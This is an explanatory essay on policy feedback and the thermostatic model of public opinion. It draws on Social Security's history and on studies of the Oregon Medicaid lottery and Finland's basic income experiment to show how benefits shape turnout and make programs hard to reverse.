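# Policy feedback and the thermostat: how public programs become hard to reverse

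## How public opinion can reverse a policy and how a policy can protect itself

Policy feedback is the effect of a policy on later politics and, through politics, on the policy's own future. A pension law creates pensioners who vote, an agency that pays them, and workers who save less because they expect a pension. A later government that considers changing the law will face all of them. Research has found that public opinion often works in the opposite direction. The public tends to want less of something when government does more of it, and more when government cuts back. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is cold and stops once it is warm.

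The thermostat and policy feedback theories make different predictions about how easily a country can undo a government program. If public opinion corrects every policy that goes too far, a mistaken program should not last long, but if programs build their own support, an early decision can bind people for generations, whether it was good or bad. This is an old question for pensions and health insurance, and a newer one for AI services, to which people can hand over tasks and decisions they used to keep.

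### The thermostat

A person can want a certain level of policy, and a person can want more or less than the government now provides. The second kind of wanting, the relative preference, depends on the first but is a different quantity. Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of Democracy*, a working paper that shares its title with their later book, write the relation as an equation:

R = P* − P

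P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the level it gets, and R is the relative preference. If P rises while P* stays the same, R must fall.

Suppose a government spends $80 billion a year on childcare, and the median voter (the one in the middle if everyone is lined up by how much spending they want) would like $100 billion. The preferred level, P*, is 100, so R, the gap between preferred and actual spending, is 20, and polls show that the public wants more. The government raises spending to $95 billion, and R drops to 5. A later government raises it to $110 billion. R is now −10, and voters who used to ask for more ask for less, although their views on childcare haven't changed and P* is still 100.

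Real voters do not have such a figure in mind, and Wlezien thought it close to absurd to suppose that they do. The model only requires that some people want more than others and that they notice roughly which way policy is going. Because voters have no exact figure in mind, pollsters rarely ask about P*. They ask whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount, which measures R. The General Social Survey, an American poll, has asked that question since 1973. Wlezien subtracted the share answering "too much" from the share answering "too little" and called the result net support.

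Wlezien's clearest result concerns defense between 1977 and 1991. Each additional percentage point of growth in inflation-adjusted defense appropriations lowered net support for more defense spending by about 2.7 points. Net support rose when Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union rose, which he used as a proxy for a change in P*, the public's preferred level of spending. It also drifted upward by about 11.5 points a year for reasons outside the model. At those rates, appropriations had to grow by a little over 4 percent a year just to keep net support from rising. He had only fifteen annual observations, but the estimated effect of appropriations barely changed when he dropped the two years with the largest increases.

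Wlezien found a weaker public response to social spending than to defense spending. He detected no response to the individual budgets for cities, education, the environment and health, and only a small response to the welfare budget. People did respond to total spending across the five areas, but a 1 percent increase in that total lowered net support by only about 0.18 points. His explanation is that the public hears much less about social budgets than about defense. That may be right, but his data cannot rule out that a growing social program also raises the level of it that people want, in which case P* and P rise together and R hardly changes.

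Soroka and Wlezien's *Degrees of Democracy* (2010) compares the public to a thermostat and policymakers to a furnace, which must respond to the thermostat's signal for the temperature to change. They tested both parts of this model across nineteen policy areas in the United States, Britain and Canada. They found that the public adjusts to policy and governments respond to the public, to degrees that vary with the prominence of the issue and how a country divides power among its institutions. They attribute an inattentive public's ability to keep up to television and newspaper coverage, which they find gives a good signal of the direction of national policy. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), they add that the response comes from the public as a whole, not just its best-informed members.

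In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner argue that the thermostat model applies only to issues on which the parties divide, which make up most of what pollsters ask about. On issues where opinion follows a shift in a society's values, they find long trends in one direction and no correction.

### How a policy changes the politics around it

The other idea goes back at least to 1935, when the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in a study of the American tariff that "new policies create a new politics." For decades afterward, political scientists mostly continued to study how politics shapes policy. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, brought together the scattered work that had begun to study how policy shapes politics, and sorted it by how a policy has its effects and whom it affects.

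He gave two answers to the first question, resource effects and interpretive effects. Resource effects come from the money, time, skills or organization that a policy gives people, and from the incentives attached to them. Interpretive effects come from what people learn from a policy about government and their own standing. Either kind can reach interest groups, officials or the mass public, so there are six possible routes from a policy to later politics. Four mechanisms along these routes matter most for whether a program lasts.

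The most familiar way a policy protects itself is that its beneficiaries organize. After Congress first made Civil War pensions for Union veterans more generous, the veterans formed a self-conscious lobby and pressed for more, a case Pierson takes from the sociologist Theda Skocpol. A benefit can also give people a direct reason to join an organization. Swedish unions ran the unemployment funds, which gave workers a strong personal reason to join, and in countries with this arrangement union membership rose quickly and settled at a higher level. A program's design determines which groups organize. Swedish farm policy in the 1930s offered price supports without limits on production, which suited small farmers and helped ally them with urban workers. American farm programs of the same decade mobilized larger and richer growers, whose organization, the Farm Bureau, often worked with the opponents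 of urban liberals in Congress.

Administrators are a second source of defense. Running a program gives them skills, a budget and a reason to want to keep both. Their skills also shape what a government can try next. When the Depression came, Sweden could create jobs by building on its existing public works programs, while Britain, whose offices were good at paying unemployment benefits, found it easier to pay more of them. Of all the routes he reviews, Pierson considers the resource effects on officials the least well established.

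People and organizations also make commitments that depend on a program. In the childcare example, a parent takes a full-time job across town because there is a nursery place, a nursery company signs a ten-year lease, and a college opens a course for childcare workers. If the program ends, all of them are left with commitments that made sense only while it lasted. A government that wants to end it has to reckon with that disruption, even if none of them loves the program or joins a lobby. Pierson calls this lock-in, a term he borrows from economists who had studied why inferior technologies survive. He notes that where lock-in is strong, the alternatives stop seeming realistic and nobody fights over them, so the evidence for it is an absence of conflict.

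The fourth mechanism is psychological. People feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979. Taking away $200 a month therefore loses a politician more goodwill than granting it earned, and the blame is concentrated while the savings are spread thinly over all taxpayers. The amount of blame depends on traceability, which is how easily people can see that a benefit or a loss comes from government. Pierson follows the political scientist Douglas Arnold in stressing the length of the causal chain. A manufacturer sees at once how a tariff affects profits, whereas a shopper who complains about prices seldom thinks of trade policy. Politicians know this, and they arrange for benefits to arrive early and visibly and for costs to arrive late and indirectly. A government that seeks retrenchment (cutting a program's benefits,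 eligibility or funding) can likewise make the cuts hard to trace.

A policy may still create more opponents than supporters. American regulatory laws of the early 1970s applied across many industries, and business executives responded by founding or reviving organizations that represented firms in general, such as the Business Roundtable. The Civil War pensions produced the veterans' lobby, but middle-class reformers saw them as a scandal of party patronage, and the lesson those reformers drew helped hold back new federal social programs until the New Deal. The pensions thus built a constituency through their resource effects and opposition through their interpretive effects. Pierson complained that examples of feedback were easy to find but that hardly anyone had established how often it occurs or under what conditions.

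### Wanting less and turning against

It is tempting to treat the thermostatic response as simply the opposite of self-reinforcing feedback, the kind that strengthens support for a policy or raises the cost of reversing it. The equation shows why that is too quick. The thermostatic response works through P. Feedback on opinion works through P*, the level people want, which the childcare example held fixed. Let the government raise childcare spending from 80 to 95 again, starting from a preferred level of 100 and so from an R of 20, and let the expansion itself move the preferred level:

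| Effect of the expansion on the level people want | P* afterwards | R afterwards | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5 | Thermostatic response only |
| Raises it by less than spending rose | 110 | 15 | Self-reinforcing feedback, partly hidden by the thermostatic response |
| Raises it by more than spending rose | 120 | 25 | Self-reinforcing feedback strong enough to feed further expansion |
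| Lowers it | 70 | −25 | Self-undermining feedback on top of the thermostatic response |

In the second row, people want more childcare than ever, but a pollster who asks whether they want "more or less" will find that demand for more has fallen. In the last row, the program's own effects have eroded its support. This can happen because the program imposes losses nobody foresaw, because politicians stir up voters over those losses, or because voters become aware of better alternatives. Voters there want less than the government spent before the expansion. A thermostatic response alone cannot produce that result, because it only corrects an overshoot back to 100. It therefore cannot by itself explain the abolition of a program that people originally wanted.

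In *Beyond Positive and Negative*, Busemeyer, Abrassart and Nezi also distinguish demand for more spending from views about what government should do. Demand may fall simply because citizens are content with a generous welfare state as it stands, even if those views haven't changed. They give the Nordic countries as a likely example. Governments there have introduced markets into parts of their public services, often at the public's request, without dismantling the welfare model.

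Much of the confusion comes from vocabulary. In engineering, negative feedback counteracts a disturbance and positive feedback amplifies it. The thermostat is negative feedback in this sense. But writers on the welfare state often call feedback positive when it keeps a policy in place, and negative when a policy's bad consequences turn people against it. Scholars of political agendas stay closer to the engineering usage, and use "positive feedback" for the runaway process that breaks a policy's stability. Busemeyer and colleagues observe that the same phrase can therefore mean stability in one literature and change in another. The terms "self-reinforcing" and "self-undermining" avoid this ambiguity because they describe what happens to the policy's support.

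### Cuts and expansions as tests

Both theories predict resistance to a cut. In the thermostat model, policy (P) has fallen, so the public's relative preference (R) rises and more people want the money restored. In the feedback account, organized beneficiaries fight the loss. When a government tries and fails to shrink a popular program, researchers therefore learn little about which force stopped it.

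Busemeyer and colleagues open their article with American public opinion in 2017. Under a new Republican administration, support for public spending rose across the board, which they count as evidence for the thermostat. The Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010, had more supporters than opponents for the first time in years, which they count as evidence for self-reinforcing feedback. They may be right about the law, but its standing improved just as its repeal became a real possibility, and a thermostatic public could well have behaved the same way. It would help to know whose opinions changed, because a thermostatic response should appear among people with no stake in the program, while resource effects should be strongest among those who receive something from it.

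The thermostat model and self-reinforcing feedback predict different responses to a program's expansion. In the thermostat model, the public then wants less, or at least a smaller increase than before. With self-reinforcing feedback, support grows as more people enroll and come to rely on the program. In *In the Mood for Democracy?*, Claassen tested the two predictions on support for democracy itself, using measures covering 135 countries and up to 30 years. Support fell after democracy increased, which is a thermostatic effect, and Claassen found little sign of the pattern many scholars had expected, in which democracy creates its own demand as citizens grow up with it. The result is a strong reason not to assume that people come to support whatever they have. It applies only partly to pensions or subsidies, however, because these programs, unlike democracy, make regular payments to an identifiable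 group.

Even a clean expansion needs careful interpretation, because a question about "more or less" can show falling demand while a question about keeping or repealing the program shows rising support, and both answers can be true (see the second row of the table). The thermostat model also describes changes from one year to the next, while Pierson's mechanisms may need decades, since people first have to retire, sign leases or grow up with a program. Busemeyer and colleagues point out that neither force can dominate everywhere. If self-reinforcing feedback always dominated, welfare states would hardly ever change course, and they do. If public correction were the only force, it would seem to push countries toward similar levels of spending over the long run, and it wouldn't explain why Swedes and Americans want such different amounts to begin with. The public probably makes short-run corrections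 around a preferred level that past policy has helped to set. Some researchers, such as Breznau (2017) in *Positive Returns and Equilibrium*, model the two forces as parts of one loop.

### Survival without popularity

Public support is only one reason a program survives. A policy is entrenched when it has become hard to reverse, whether or not a majority still wants it. The public can prefer less of a program than it has (a negative R) for years without a cut, because public opinion changes policy only when lawmakers are able to act on it. In the United States, a repeal has to pass both chambers of Congress, usually with enough votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and then be signed by the president or survive a veto. Political scientists call these stages veto points. They make a program hard to enact and, once it exists, hard for a later majority to repeal.

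Organized groups can also protect a policy out of public view. Regulators often depend on the industry they regulate for information and skilled people, and Pierson notes that this dependence gives the industry influence over policy that it lacked before the regulation began. He also describes large tax breaks that avoid the yearly scrutiny Congress gives to ordinary spending. No event puts them on the agenda, and their benefits go disproportionately to small groups of wealthy people. Most voters have never heard of these tax breaks, so they can't object to them. Low traceability therefore protects the tax breaks, although it weakens ordinary benefits by leaving them without grateful defenders.

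A program can also shrink even though it is well liked. This can happen when its payments are fixed in dollars, prices rise, and nobody can get an increase through the same veto points. The erosion of a program whose rules stay the same while conditions change is called drift. Neither a poll on support for the program nor a search of the statutes for cuts would reveal it.

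## Social Security and the constituency it created

Social Security, the federal pension program of the United States, pays retired workers and their dependents, the survivors of workers who die, and people with disabilities. A tax on wages supplies most of its money. In December 2025 it paid 70 million people. It is the best-known example of self-reinforcing feedback, because politicians who propose cutting it usually regret doing so. Yet for its first fifteen years it had few recipients, and Congress repeatedly refused to collect the taxes meant to finance it.

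### A weak start

Congress created the pension in 1935 as one of seven programs in a single law, and most members showed little interest in it. They cared more about Old-Age Assistance, which gave the states federal money for means-tested payments (limited to old people poor enough to qualify). The pension covered slightly more than half of all workers and left out farm workers, household servants and the self-employed. Monthly benefits were not due to begin until 1942. According to *The Development of Social Security in America* (DeWitt 2010), the first payment of any kind was a lump sum of 17 cents to a Cleveland streetcar driver who had worked one day under the program and paid five cents in tax.

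Workers and employers each paid 1 percent of wages, and the law scheduled increases to 3 percent each by 1949. Congress canceled all of these increases in eight separate acts. In *Financing Social Security, 1939–1949* (2007), DeWitt traces the first cancellation to a bargain in which the Roosevelt administration accepted the lower taxes and smaller reserve fund that Republicans wanted in exchange for larger benefits. The war then brought nearly full employment, and the fund grew so quickly that further freezes seemed affordable. DeWitt calculates from the actuaries' archives that the program was probably out of long-range balance for much of the decade. Congress had no usable long-range estimate, partly because of pressures within the program's own board against releasing clear figures.

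In 1950 Old-Age Assistance still paid more on average than the pension program and reached more people. The pension law also had no provision for inflation. Ida May Fuller, a retired legal secretary in Vermont, received the first monthly check in January 1940, for $22.54. Her benefit had not changed by the end of the decade, although prices had risen by about 70 percent. Because of this drift, an opponent of the program in 1949 could have let it weaken by doing nothing.

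### An earned right

Roosevelt had insisted that the pension be funded only by its own payroll tax, not by general revenue. In 1941 Luther Gulick, a public administration expert working at the Treasury, suggested to him that this tax had been a mistake. Gulick wrote down Roosevelt's answer, which the Social Security Administration's historian published in *Luther Gulick Memorandum re: Famous FDR Quote* (2005). Roosevelt conceded the economic point but said the contributions were there to give people a legal, moral and political right to their pensions, so that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program."

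The payroll deduction was a deliberate attempt to produce an interpretive effect. A worker who sees it on every pay slip for forty years thinks of the pension as his own money coming back. The accounting never quite matched that belief, because low earners get back a larger share of their wages than high earners, and the first generation of pensioners received far more than their contributions could have bought. Amendments in 1939 further loosened the link between contributions and benefits. They moved the first monthly payments up to 1940, added benefits for wives, widows and children at no extra tax, and raised the pensions of early retirees while lowering those of later ones. Giving the most to people who would retire soonest was likely to win the program defenders quickly.

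The 1950 amendments rescued the pension from its rival. They raised benefits by an average of 77 percent, which did little more than make up for inflation since 1940, and brought in 10 million more workers. Coverage rose from 60 percent of civilian workers in 1950 to 83 percent in 1955. For the next two decades, Congress could raise benefits at little visible cost. Wages grew about 2 percent a year faster than prices, while the actuaries assumed no growth, so lawmakers kept finding more money than they had expected and spent it on pensioners. The growing constituency of pensioners surely helped the program expand, but the unexpected money explains part of the expansion.

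These decades of growth without a backlash can be consistent with the thermostat model. If the public had wanted a decent pension for nearly everyone from the start, the relative preference would have stayed positive through every increase until the program provided one.

In 1972 Congress attached automatic cost-of-living increases, starting in 1975, to a bill raising the limit on the national debt. DeWitt finds this surprisingly casual for so large a change. Pensions would now keep up with inflation unless Congress passed a law to stop them, so the veto points that had made every increase harder to pass now protected benefits from cuts. It is not clear that the change made pensioners better off, though, since Congress had raised benefits by 391 percent between 1940 and 1974 without automatic increases, while prices rose 252 percent.

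### The officials who ran it

*Policymaking for Social Security* (1979), by the political scientist Martha Derthick, is the standard history of how this happened, and it focuses on officials. It describes a small group of specialists who dominated policy for decades and made any reduction of benefits a forbidden topic. They defended the program during the Second World War, when it had hardly any pensioners to defend it. Later they shaped the agenda of the advisory councils that Congress relied on for recommendations, and they lobbied Congress and presidents for expansion.

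They preferred small steps that made the next one easier. In 1954 Congress was not ready to pay pensions to disabled workers, but it agreed to a "disability freeze," which kept years of disability from lowering a worker's eventual retirement pension. To apply the freeze, officials had to decide who was disabled, and cash benefits would require the same decision. When Congress took up cash benefits in 1956, the offices and procedures for making that decision already existed, which weakened the objection that nobody could administer such a program. The measure passed by what was in effect a single vote.

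The officials could also block a proposal, as the economist Paul Romer recounts from Derthick's book in *Martha Derthick and Policymaking for Social Security*. In 1953 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, proposed closing Old-Age Assistance and immediately giving everyone over 65 a pension paid for by the payroll tax. Conservative Republicans took up the plan. Program executives feared that a pension for people who had never contributed would look like the dole and might discredit the whole system. As civil servants they could not attack the plan in public, so they gave analyses to sympathetic staff at the American Federation of Labor, who passed them to reporters. The Eisenhower administration declined to back the plan, and it failed. Five years later, 35 percent of people over 65 still did not qualify for a pension.

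Old people who stood to gain from the Chamber's plan gave it no organized support. The officials were protecting the program's design, and this hurt many of the elderly poor, so administrators did not simply speak for beneficiaries. The officials may have been right about the long run, since the contributory program survived and grew, but their choice left some people without coverage until they died.

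The historian Eric Yellin thinks Derthick saw the influence of officials everywhere because she studied mainly officials. *Bringing the Constituents Back In* draws on thousands of letters that ordinary people sent to Congress about the program in the 1950s, many of them from people who had never written before. In 1949 officials asked for nearly universal coverage and for disability insurance, but Congress left out disability insurance and excluded doctors and other professionals who had written in to object. In 1956 the Senate overruled its own Finance Committee on women's retirement age after women protested by mail. Yellin admits that he cannot tie a particular letter to a particular vote. His evidence is consistent with officials drawing up the proposals and constituents influencing who was let in and when. It does little to weaken Derthick's account of the 1940s, when officials had few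 letter-writing pensioners to rely on.

### Paying twice

A third defense doesn't depend on lobbying. Social Security is largely a pay-as-you-go system, in which today's workers pay taxes that fund the pensions of today's retirees. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) puts the ratio at about 2.6 workers per beneficiary. At that ratio, if every retiree gets $1,300 a month, each worker pays $500. Now suppose the government wants to replace the system with private accounts, in which workers save the same $500 for their own old age.

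| Situation | Worker pays for current retirees | Worker saves for own retirement | Retiree receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present system | $500 | $0 | $1,300 |
| Switch, and stop paying current retirees | $0 | $500 | $0 |
| Switch, and keep the promise to current retirees | $500 | $500 | $1,300 |
| After the last pensioner of the old system has died | $0 | $500 | Income from own savings |

The third row shows the double payment. One generation has to support its parents under the old rules and itself under the new ones, and only its children enjoy the last row. Campbell (2012), in *Policy Makes Mass Politics*, credits Pierson with showing that this problem obstructs private accounts in the United States. The government can borrow the second $500 and spread the burden over later generations, but someone still has to service the debt. Advocates of private accounts can answer that the debt is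 not new, since the government already owes those pensions and merely doesn't record them as borrowing. That is sound economics, but as soon as the reform begins, the unrecorded obligation becomes a very large recorded debt that can be traced to the reform.

A public pension program also becomes more expensive to end as people build up claims to benefits. In 1940 hardly anyone drew a Social Security pension, and workers had paid in for only three years. By the 1970s nearly every older American had a claim, and most workers had contributed for decades. The 1950 amendments brought in more contributors, whom a later reformer would also have to compensate.

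### What Campbell measured

The evidence that Social Security changed its recipients' politics comes mostly from the political scientist Andrea Campbell, who presented it at length in a 2003 book. Older Americans were once the least politically active age group. By the early 1980s, as Campbell recounts in *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens* (2012), they had overtaken younger people in voting, giving to campaigns and contacting officials. She suggests that the program contributed to this change in three ways. It gave older people money and, by making retirement possible, free time. It gave them a visible stake in what government did. It also made "senior citizens" a group that parties and membership organizations for older Americans, such as AARP, could recruit.

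The sharpest test of whether dependence on Social Security drives political activity compares recipients by income. Richer Americans normally take part in politics more than poorer ones, in nearly every kind of activity. But poor retirees depend far more on Social Security, which in 1992 supplied about 80 percent of the income of the poorest two-fifths of older people and 18 percent of the income of the richest fifth. If dependence matters, the usual pattern should reverse when the subject is Social Security. Campbell tested this in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* (2002), using a 1990 survey in which recipients reported whether in the past five years they had contacted an official to complain about Social Security payments, considered a candidate's position on the payments when voting, or donated to a campaign partly because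 of them. With education, age, sex, race, marital status and work held constant, complaints fell steadily as income rose. Voting and giving with Social Security in mind rose with income at first and then fell.

This striking pattern rests on little data. Only 235 people aged 65 or over answered these questions, and in Campbell's model the chance of having complained is at most about 6 percent, even at the lowest incomes, so the curve probably depends on fewer than twenty people who complained. The estimated effect of income on complaints is smaller than its standard error, although Campbell reports that income and its square are significant when tested together. The question also does not distinguish complaints about a late check from protests against a proposed cut, and people who live on their checks have more reason to make either.

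The letters sent to Congress after threats to the program are better evidence. Letters from older people surged when the Reagan administration proposed cuts in 1981, and surveys from that decade show that people responded in proportion to what a given proposal would cost them. A thermostatic response alone would not vary with how much each person stood to lose.

Even so, this evidence is all correlational. Nearly every older American receives Social Security, so there is no similar group without it for comparison. As the program grew, Medicare (health insurance for older people) began, and each generation reached old age with more schooling than the last. Either change could also have raised participation. Ternullo's *The Electoral Effects of Social Policy* gets closer to cause and effect by using differences in how states expanded Old-Age Assistance between 1932 and 1940. Higher payments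 raised turnout in counties with many older people, but paying a larger share of the elderly did not. The program was means-tested and recipients had not paid into it, so a benefit can raise turnout even when people don't feel they earned it, though that feeling may add to the effect.

### The private accounts plan of 2005

President George W. Bush made private accounts the main domestic goal of his second term. Workers under 55 could have put up to 4 percentage points of the 12.4 percent payroll tax into investment accounts in return for a smaller regular pension. Everyone aged 55 or over would have stayed in the old system with full benefits. In the worked example, if every worker took the offer, each would divert about $160 of the $500, and the government would have to find about $420 a month elsewhere for every retiree. Bush's party controlled both chambers of Congress, but neither chamber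 voted on the plan.

Campbell counts the plan's defeat among the victories of older citizens over threats to their program. They did fight the plan, but it exempted them, so narrow self-interest doesn't fully explain their opposition. Perhaps they did not trust the exemption, or they were thinking of their children, or the organizations that spoke for them had their own reasons to keep the program whole. The plan also faced other serious obstacles. Senate Democrats were united and had enough votes to filibuster, the transition required heavy borrowing, and the accounts alone would not have closed the program's long-term deficit. The defeat is therefore good evidence that a mature pay-as-you-go pension is hard to replace, but much weaker evidence that pensioners were the reason.

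### Protected benefits and postponed repairs

Support for the program remains very broad. The Roosevelt Institute (2026) reports that 77 percent of Republicans and 83 percent of Democrats oppose benefit cuts. Its finances, however, have worsened. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) puts the deficit over the next 75 years at 4.42 percent of taxable wages, up from 3.82 percent a year earlier, mainly because the trustees now expect fewer births. Closing it with taxes alone, starting now, would cost a worker earning $60,000 and their employer together roughly $2,650 more a year. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026) calls the shortfall the largest in nearly half a century. The trustees expect the retirement fund to run out of reserves in late 2032, one calendar quarter earlier than they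 projected in 2025. Incoming taxes would then cover 78 percent of benefits.

Congress has recently widened the gap. In January 2025 President Biden signed a bipartisan law repealing two rules, from 1977 and 1983, that had reduced benefits for people who also had a pension from government work outside Social Security. In July a tax law extended lower income tax rates and gave people over 65 a temporary extra deduction. These changes will reduce the trust funds' revenue, because the funds receive part of the income tax that retirees pay on their benefits.

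The Social Security Administration has proved easier to cut than the benefits it pays. In 1994 Congress made the agency independent and, as the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Schedule Policy/Career and the Social Security Administration* (2025) explains, limited it to 20 political posts below the top five. That limit did not protect ordinary staff. In February 2025 the agency announced that it would shrink its workforce from about 57,000 to 50,000, and in March that people applying for pensions could no longer prove their identity by telephone. After protests from AARP and others, it backed down on the telephone rule but kept the staffing target. Callers notice at once when the agency refuses to deal with them by phone, but delays caused by staff cuts are much harder to trace to a decision.

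Protection from cuts has not always blocked repairs. The indexing formula of 1972 contained an error that inflated the pensions of new retirees. In 1977 Congress corrected it for new pensioners only, in a package that took 74 percent of its savings from benefits. In 1983, with the trust fund months from running out, Congress raised the retirement age for people who would retire after 2000. The 1983 law also affected people already retired, by delaying a cost-of-living increase for six months and making part of some pensions taxable, but the higher retirement age supplied about 90 percent of its long-run savings from benefit changes. The constituency therefore seems to protect current recipients better than future ones, though not completely. Benefits that recipients can see still pass easily. In 2000 Congress voted 522 to 0, across both chambers, to let people past the full retirement age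 keep their whole pension while working.

Pensioners are only partly to blame for the delay since 1983. Congress froze the payroll tax eight times in the 1940s, when there were few pensioners, so lawmakers evidently need no pressure from beneficiaries to put off an unpopular tax. They have also found ways to postpone the choice. When the separate disability fund ran low in the past, lawmakers borrowed between the funds or diverted payroll tax from the retirement fund, according to the National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare's *Highlights of the 2026 Report* (2026).

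The disability fund is too small to cover the retirement fund's shortfall. If Congress passes nothing before the reserves run out, current law will cut pensions by 22 percent for both current and future retirees. The veto points that protected benefits after 1972 would then keep the cut in place. Older voters will want Congress to act, and the least painful course for lawmakers is probably to cover the gap from general revenue. Roosevelt refused to use that source because he wanted pensioners to be able to say they had paid for their own pensions.

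## Causal evidence on whether receiving benefits makes people vote

Campbell had no similar group without Social Security to compare with her pensioners. With benefits for the poor, researchers can compare people who get them with people who don't, but the two groups differ in other ways. People enroll in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for Americans with low incomes, because they are poor and often because they are ill, and poor or ill people tend to vote less whatever insurance they have. Suppose 30 percent of a town's Medicaid recipients vote and 50 percent of its other residents do. Medicaid may have discouraged the recipients from voting, but if only 27 percent of them would have voted without it, the program raised their turnout and the simple comparison gets the direction of the effect wrong.

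Researchers can adjust for income, education and health only as well as they have measured them, and surveys measure income poorly. Governments can also bias the results by steering money to places where they need votes. De La O points out in *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?* that a study will understate how many votes the money won if incumbents favor districts where they are weak, and overstate it if they favor districts where they are strong. People also tell interviewers that they voted when they did not. The best studies therefore combine official voting records with a lottery for benefits, or with an accident of timing or geography that works nearly as well.

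A benefit can change whether people vote, whether they vote for the government that introduced it, whether they support the program, and whether they act to defend it. Even a perfect study of turnout would measure only the first of these outcomes, and they need not change together. In Ternullo's study, larger Old-Age Assistance payments raised turnout by about 0.9 percentage points where many older people lived, but they also lowered Roosevelt's vote in Republican-leaning counties, because they brought older Republicans to the polls.

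### The Oregon lottery

In 2008 Oregon had about 10,000 places to fill in a Medicaid program for adults aged 19 to 64, and about 90,000 people joined the waiting list. The state drew names at random in eight rounds between March and September. Winners could apply for themselves and their households, but still had to show they had been uninsured for six months, had an income below the federal poverty level and had less than $2,000 in assets. Baicker and Finkelstein (2018), in *The Impact of Medicaid Expansion on Voter Participation*, matched 74,922 people from the list to Oregon's voting records.

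In the presidential election that November, 33.8 percent of lottery losers voted, and turnout among winners was 0.69 percentage points higher. This difference is the intent-to-treat estimate, the effect of offering people something whether or not they end up with it. It is small partly because most winners never got insurance. About 60 percent sent back an application, and the state found about half of those applicants ineligible. By the election, winning had raised a person's chance of having had Medicaid by about 27 percentage points.

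The effect of having Medicaid can be estimated from the effect of winning the lottery. Compared with 1,000 losers, about 270 more of 1,000 winners have Medicaid and about 7 more vote. If winning affects voting only by getting people insured, those 7 votes come from the 270, or roughly 2.5 extra votes for every 100 people insured. This is an instrumental-variable estimate, in which the lottery is the instrument, a source of random variation in who has coverage. The estimate describes people who got Medicaid because they won, and it may not hold for people who would have enrolled anyway or who wouldn't have enrolled even if they had won.

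The assumption that winning affects voting only through insurance is called the exclusion restriction, and Baicker and Finkelstein acknowledge that it may be false here. Winning something from the government might itself make a person more willing to vote. A 1993 federal law also requires public assistance offices to offer applicants voter registration forms, so even those the state turned down could have registered. If the 7 extra votes came from all 600 or so winners who applied, the effect is a little over 1 point per applicant, and insurance may have had little to do with it. The intent-to-treat estimate doesn't depend on this assumption. It is also arguably more useful to a government, which can make people eligible but can't make them enroll.

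The estimates are also imprecise. If Medicaid had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7 percent of the time. A later copy of the voting records gives 2.1 points instead of 2.5, which is weaker evidence, but the result becomes slightly stronger statistically after adjusting for who had voted before the lottery. Nearly all of the gain was among men, whose turnout rose by 5.4 points from just under 30 percent, compared with an estimated 0.4 points for women. The gain was also larger in counties that voted for Barack Obama. Baicker and Finkelstein chose these groups in advance rather than searching the results for a striking one, but it is not obvious why health insurance would raise turnout among men but hardly among women.

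Registration rose by similar amounts in the same groups, though not by enough to rule out chance. Baicker and Finkelstein take this as a sign that the extra voters were newly registered. The pattern would also fit if registration forms in the benefit office caused much of the increase in turnout.

They found no gain in the November 2010 election and concluded that the effect was temporary, but the evidence for this is weak. In late 2009 Oregon began a new lottery and invited the earlier losers to join, which gradually depleted the comparison group. The estimate for November 2010, adjusted for earlier voting, is a fall of 5.2 points, with a margin of error of more than 8 points either way, so a gain as large as the one in 2008 remains possible. In the local, primary and special elections up to June 2010, the estimated gain was 2.4 points, nearly the same as in 2008, although chance could more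 easily have produced it.

Better support for a temporary effect comes from the Affordable Care Act, which let states extend Medicaid to more adults in 2014. Joshua Clinton and Michael Sances used the geography of that expansion to estimate its effects. Baicker and Finkelstein report that in this study turnout rose in the 2014 congressional elections but not in the 2016 presidential election, even though the increase in registration lasted. They find this puzzling because people still had their insurance and other research suggests that voting is a habit. One possible explanation is that parties and campaigners, rather than the insurance, got people to vote in 2014. That is less convincing for Oregon, where the lottery was an administrative way to allocate scarce places and few people contested it.

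### Money or the conditions attached to it

Finland's basic income experiment helps separate the effect of the money from the effect of its rules. From January 2017 to December 2018, the government paid €560 a month to 2,000 people chosen at random from those receiving the minimum unemployment benefit. Nobody could refuse to take part. Another 173,222 people stayed on the ordinary benefit, which was worth about the same, but they lost it if they found a job and risked a penalty if they stopped looking for one. The 2,000 kept their money in both cases.

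Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen (2024), in *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, followed these people into the municipal elections of April 2017. Many voting districts did not yet keep electronic records, so the study covers only 655 recipients and 53,867 people in the comparison group. About 36 percent of the comparison group voted, and turnout among recipients was 2.9 percentage points higher, a difference of about 19 voters. The estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, because its precision depends mostly on the size of the smaller group.

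Basic income had a larger effect on turnout among people who were neither very likely nor very unlikely to vote. Hirvonen and colleagues used age, education and other facts from before the experiment to rank people by how likely they were to vote. Basic income raised turnout by 6.5 percentage points in the middle half of that ranking and made no detectable difference in the top and bottom quarters. The researchers expected this pattern because studies of election campaigns had found that campaigns raise turnout among people who are undecided about voting, but not among those who always or never vote.

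The gain in the middle group was still 4.9 points in the April 2019 parliamentary election, four months after the payments ended. By 2021 it had shrunk to 3.3 points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The 2019 estimate for all recipients was smaller and too imprecise to provide much evidence, so the evidence that the effect lasted comes from the middle group. Finland registers voters automatically, so registration forms don't complicate this result as they do the Oregon one.

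Extra money does not seem to explain the Finnish gain in turnout. Recipients who stayed unemployed for most of 2017 had about the same income as the comparison group, yet their turnout was 5.4 points higher. Those who worked for most of the year received basic income on top of their wages, but their turnout was no higher than that of employed people in the comparison group. Hirvonen and colleagues infer that the absence of conditions mattered more than income. In a separate telephone survey, they also found that recipients had more trust in parliament, in politicians and in other people, and felt more able to influence social issues. This would be an interpretive effect, in which being trusted by officials teaches people that their opinions have some value in the political system.

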